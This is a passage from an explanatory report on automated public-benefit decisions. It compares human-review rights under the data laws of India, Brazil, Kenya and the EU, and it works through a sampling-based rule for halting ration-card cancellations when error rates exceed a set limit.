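India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no general right to human review of an automated decision. The government issued the Act's rules in November 2025, and The Hindu (2025) reported that much of the Act would take effect between late 2026 and mid-2027. LiveLaw's *Evolution Of Data Privacy Law In India* explains that one rule sets standards for the state's use of personal data in granting subsidies and benefits, but standards for handling data do not provide a check on the decision itself. An amendment that widened the exemption for personal information in the Right to Information Act took effect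 immediately, despite objections from transparency activists.

Indian courts and ministries have imposed some of the strongest requirements for independent evidence, but only for particular programmes. The Supreme Court ordered field verification of Telangana's cancelled ration cards, and the food ministry tells states to check flagged cases on the ground. A family may have to sue to enforce these requirements.

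Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but does not require a human to carry it out. If a company or agency withholds information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. Amnesty International had no such audit available in Telangana. A bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 would guarantee human review of decisions with a relevant legal impact, according to DataGuidance. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill was still before the lower house in August 2026, after a planned May vote did not take place.

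The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer. It classifies systems that help decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. The people overseeing them must have the necessary training and authority, and must be able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems.

| | Is there a general right to human review? | Must the reviewer have independent evidence? |
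|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes, on request, for solely automated decisions | No, but the agency must consider what the person supplies |
| India | No | Only in some programmes, such as ration cards |
| Brazil | A right to review, but not necessarily by a human | No |
| European Union | Yes, for most solely automated decisions | No, but the overseer must be trained and able to override the system |

The European rule would have helped Poland's counsellors, who had the power to disagree but had little time and were being watched by a ministry. It would do less for the officer with 1,000 identical forms, because training and authority do not add any facts about the families.

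### A rule for stopping

A right to review helps one person at a time, whereas a stopping rule applies to the whole system. Suppose an agency has cancelled 20,000 ration cards and promised to halt if more than 5% of the cancellations are wrong. Visitors check a random sample of 500 and find 40 wrong. The error rate is 8%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/500)). The whole range, 5.6% to 10.4%, is above the limit, so the agency halts further cancellations.

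Other results would be less clear.

| Wrong cancellations in 500 visits | Range for the true rate | Result under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | Entirely below 5% | Continue |
| 18 to 36 | Includes 5% | Unresolved |
| 37 or more | Entirely above 5% | Halt |

The rule must specify in advance what happens in the middle row. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, so it would have to pause until more visits gave a clear result. If critics had to prove harm instead, the agency could continue despite 36 wrong cancellations out of 500, and it would have a reason to keep the sample small.

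If visitors misjudge 5% of correct cancellations and miss 10% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, a reported error rate of 8% would mean a true rate of only about 3.5%. A more experienced team should therefore recheck the 40 cases reported as wrong and some of the other 460. The agency can pause cancellations during the recheck, since it can resume them later if the first visitors were wrong.

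The choice of limit is a moral judgement. A 5% limit allows one wrong cancellation for every 19 correct ones, which implies that wrongly taking a family's grain is 19 times as bad as letting an ineligible family keep it. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should set the limit at 1%. The agency should not make this choice alone, because it can count every cancellation as a saving. A legislature could set the limit when it approves the system, and the state auditor could draw the sample and publish the result.

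A halt protects families whose cards the agency has not yet cancelled. Of the 20,000 cancellations it has already made, between about 1,100 and 2,100 were wrong, and the agency still has to find the families affected. It could restore every card it cancelled for the reason with the most errors, then visit the other families whose cards it cancelled.

Benefits should also continue for families awaiting a decision, though this is expensive. If 10,000 cancellations are pending and 8% would be wrong, the agency keeps supplying 9,200 ineligible families to protect 800 eligible ones. Jharkhand sent goods worth Rs 579 a month for each card, and at that rate the ineligible families would cost about Rs 5.3 million a month. A state can bear that for a few months more easily than a poor family can go without food, but the cost is a good reason to finish the visits quickly.

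A court can also stop a system. Lawyers Hub describes how a Kenyan judge quashed the rollout of the Huduma Card, a digital identity card, because the state had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires beforehand. The ruling depended on the missing assessment, so an agency that had completed one could run a system with a high error rate without breaking that rule.

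Stopping a premium formula also leaves the insurer without a way to set premiums, so the rule needs a fallback. SHA could charge informal households the monthly minimum of KSh 300 until a formula passed the test. It would lose revenue from richer households, but Nduta's annual bill would have been KSh 3,600 instead of KSh 7,800.
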